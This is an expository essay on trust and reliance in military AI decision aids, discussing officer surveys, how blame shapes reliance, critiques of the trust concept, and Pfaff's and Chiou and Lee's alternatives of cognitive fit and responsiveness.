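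The wish for control can also affect whether people use automation. Aviators who switched the automation on themselves left it on for longer than those who responded to a prompt. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that people like to choose. Alternatively, the aviators may have chosen the tasks that automation suited best, while the prompts may have come at difficult moments that soon passed. Still, people sometimes do a job by hand to keep a feeling of control, even when they think the automation is reliable, and more information about the automation would do little to change that.

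Accountability can pull a well-informed person in either direction. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, an officer is right 80% of the time, and each error costs the army one unit. Following the aid has an expected loss of 0.1 and overruling it has a loss of 0.2, so the officer should follow it. But suppose that superiors punish an officer who follows a machine into a mistake, and that the punishment costs the officer *B* units. The officer's own expected loss from following the aid is then

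0.1 × (1 + B)

which is greater than 0.2 when *B* is more than 1. If superiors instead punish officers who overrule the software and turn out to be wrong, an officer may follow an aid that is right only 70% of the time. In neither case does the officer misjudge the aid. The army would have to change how it assigns blame, because retraining the officer's trust would achieve nothing.

### What officers mean by trust

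Lushenko's survey of war-college officers shows how many other factors affect answers about trust. Each officer imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology against a peer adversary, then rated nine versions of the scenario from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The versions varied randomly in nine features, including the AI's purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, who regulated it, and how many civilians died.

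The AI's purpose had a modest effect on trust. Officers trusted AI for intelligence collection about 0.07 more than AI for strikes, and AI for protecting forces about 0.05 more, although the second difference was only weakly significant. Trust averaged 0.70 when the technology was most precise and 0.59 when it was least precise. It averaged 0.68 when people and the AI shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI with shared control.

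International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, about as much as shared control did. Trust was almost the same under international rules (0.67) as under American ones (0.66), so the officers seem to have cared mainly that somebody was overseeing the technology. It made no clear difference whether the AI was in ground, air or space systems, or whether a rival such as China had also adopted it.

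Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. The version with the most deaths lowered it by 0.31, to an average of 0.47. This is puzzling if trust means the perceived probability that an aid is right, because the scenario stated the AI's precision separately. Some officers may have taken the deaths as evidence that the AI made mistakes, while others probably meant that they would not want to use it. One wrote of accepting civilian casualties only if the AI saved at least as many American soldiers, which is a judgement about whether the deaths are acceptable, not about the AI's reliability.

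Purpose may have had a similar effect. An aid that is right 90% of the time could be good enough to decide which photographs an analyst looks at first, but not nearly good enough to choose whom to kill. An officer who reports less trust in it for strikes may expect the same error rate in both uses but want a lower one for strikes. In that case, a trainer would be wrong to treat the lower rating as distrust and try to correct it.

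The survey also found limits to what evidence can achieve. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI would be a big part of the future and that they had to balance the two thoughts, so they might still rely on a good aid. Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI trusted it somewhat more, and suggests that political approval may shield commanders from blame when things go wrong.

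### Is "trust" only a label for what went wrong?

Some critics object to the concept itself. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that human-factors researchers rely on "folk models", which are everyday ideas presented as technical explanations. Their main example was complacency. Suppose an investigator says that a crew missed a fault because it was complacent, and the only sign of complacency is that it missed the fault. The investigator has renamed the error without explaining it, and no evidence could show the claim to be false. The same objection can be made to overtrust.

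In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to criticism of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them) as concepts. They argued that all three are distinct from performance and that researchers can measure them through ratings, behaviour and physical signs. If researchers can measure trust before an error happens, they can test whether it predicts the error.

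Ranes and colleagues' results unexpectedly support the reply. They measured trust separately from use and found that trust did not predict use, which could not have happened if the concept were purely circular. But the result also shows that trust, even when measured properly, is not necessarily a good explanation of any particular behaviour.

The objection is harder to answer for accidents. When General Vane attributed the Patriot shootdowns to "absolute trust in automation", nobody had measured the crews' trust beforehand. To avoid circularity, an investigator could look for evidence that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as what the crews said in training about the system's error rate, or how often they questioned its classifications in exercises.

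### Predictability and values

Heather Roff and David Danks argued in 2018 that people use "trust" to mean two things. One is confidence that something will behave predictably. The other is confidence in someone's values, which lets a person expect them to act well in situations neither has foreseen. Soldiers rely on this second kind when they follow a comrade. Predictability is not enough to earn it, and it is doubtful that an autonomous weapon could have the values this kind of trust requires.

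Suppose a drone always flies back to its launch site when it loses its radio link. Its behavior is predictable, and its operator's trust can be perfectly calibrated. If medics have set up an aid station on the launch site, the drone will still return there, while a human pilot would see the problem and land elsewhere. Because the pilot had never faced that situation, the operator's confidence in the pilot would rest on what the pilot cares about.

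Lee and See's account partly covers this case, because purpose is one of their three bases for trust. An operator who knows that nobody designed the drone to look for people on the ground can predict the danger. But people can learn only the limits of a machine's abilities from its purpose, while a comrade's values suggest what the comrade will do beyond such limits. Lushenko groups Roff and Danks's first kind of trust with other definitions based on expected performance.

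For a decision-support system that labels vehicles, the first kind of trust seems enough, because a person still decides what to do with the label. The objection is stronger for weapons that select their own targets. Calibration helps people judge whether such a weapon will do what its designers intended in familiar conditions, but it doesn't settle whether to send the weapon into conditions nobody has foreseen.

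### Does calibration put the burden on the operator?

Another criticism is that calibrated trust makes the operator responsible for a mismatch that other people created. If a classifier fails in snow but its display still shows 90%, it is correct to say that the operator overtrusted it, but this blames the person least able to fix the problem. It can also hide what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse.

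The usual reply is that calibration is a match between trust and capability, and either can change. Lee and See's 2004 paper is subtitled "Designing for appropriate reliance", and much of its advice is for designers. An army can retrain the operator, correct the display, improve the classifier or ban its use in snow, and each of these would bring trust and capability closer together.

Training is often the cheapest of the four, so the complaint is a fair criticism of how institutions use the idea. Asking whether another crew would have done the same, as in the Patriot shootdowns, would be a useful safeguard here too.

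Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, draws on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose their skills. Greater reliability can increase the danger, but only if the loss of attention and skill lets through more errors than the added reliability prevents. An aid that is right 99% of the time lets through at most one error per 100 uses, even if nobody checks it, compared with two for an aid that is right 90% of the time and whose user catches eight of every ten errors. The argument is stronger when the aid's reliability can suddenly drop, since the user may by then have lost the habit of checking or the ability to notice errors.

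### Reliability or fit?

Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, goes further and argues that reliability is a much better standard for some kinds of AI than for others. Pfaff accepts it for software that classifies objects, because people can in principle check whether a vehicle was a tank and retrain the software if it got the answer wrong. It works much less well for AI that writes plans or predicts what an enemy intends. A plan can fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed for reasons the planners never understood. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not.

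For mysteries, Pfaff proposes judging how well the whole team of people, software and procedures fits its environment. There are three parts to this "cognitive fit":

- Representational fit is whether the team detects the relevant information and presents it intelligibly, without excessive cost.
- Inferential fit is whether it produces plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action.
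- Adaptive fit is whether those explanations support timely decisions, and whether feedback leads the team to revise them.

Commanders would assess all three repeatedly and watch for signs that the team's understanding was drifting away from events. Pfaff compares the resulting trust to people's trust in their own senses, which grows through constant use.

This has an advantage over trust ratings because it directs attention to how the team performs. Hartzler and colleagues found that trust ratings did not predict which missions would go well. This focus also suits language models, which can now draft whole plans that nobody can mark right or wrong.

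But the line between puzzles and mysteries is less sharp than Pfaff suggests. Nobody can know today whether an enemy brigade will attack this week, but the answer will be clear next week. If a system makes 100 such predictions with 70% confidence, and about 70 come true, its confidence is calibrated in the same sense as a weather forecaster's. The Brier score is designed to score such predictions. Calibration is harder to judge for questions that are never resolved, such as whether a rejected plan would have worked better.

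The decision to adopt a plan can also be judged even if the plan fails. Under strategy-graded reliance, the test is whether the commander had good reason at the time to expect the plan to beat the alternatives. Staff could compare many AI-assisted plans with unaided ones in exercises where an opposing team tries to defeat both kinds.

Judgments of fit also seem to need calibration. Pfaff says commanders could use measures of fit to learn whether a system is good enough for a specific mission, environment and time. But a commander can wrongly judge a system good enough, just as an operator can be wrong about a classifier. Pfaff gives no scores or thresholds for detecting this error, so for now an inspector would find fit harder to check than reliability.

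Pfaff writes that predators need not catch all the prey they chase, "just enough to survive". The comparison works for missed opportunities, but a commander who strikes the wrong building has done more than miss an opportunity. A team can adapt quickly and win while making many such errors, so any measure of fit for targeting would need to count them.

### Responsiveness

Erin Chiou and John Lee proposed another change of emphasis in 2021. Lee ran the pasteuriser experiments and wrote the 2004 paper with See, so the proposal partly revises his own work. They argue that matching trust to a machine's capability made sense when the machine did a fixed job and a person supervised it. More capable automation can affect what people want and do, and people affect it in turn. Chiou and Lee therefore put more weight on responsiveness, meaning how well the automation adjusts to the person and the situation.

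Hartzler and colleagues' drones provide a small example. The software calculated each flight path from the drone's position at that moment and did not update it as the drone moved. A participant who accepted a suggestion that had been right half a minute earlier sent the drone back to its old position before it could start the path. Trusting the software more would only have led participants to accept more outdated paths, whereas recalculating the path would have solved the problem.

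A responsive aid could also help people act on what they know. If it detects an analyst overruling it in clear weather, where it is usually right, it could prompt the analyst to look again. The prompts in the aviators' experiment were a crude version of this, since they appeared when performance dropped. Aviators accepted them more often when they were busy.

However, people may trust a responsive machine more even if it is no more accurate. A planning assistant that quickly adapts to a commander's preferences is pleasant to work with, but it may keep producing plans based on the commander's own mistaken idea of where the enemy is. The commander would still need to know how often the assistant's assessments are right.
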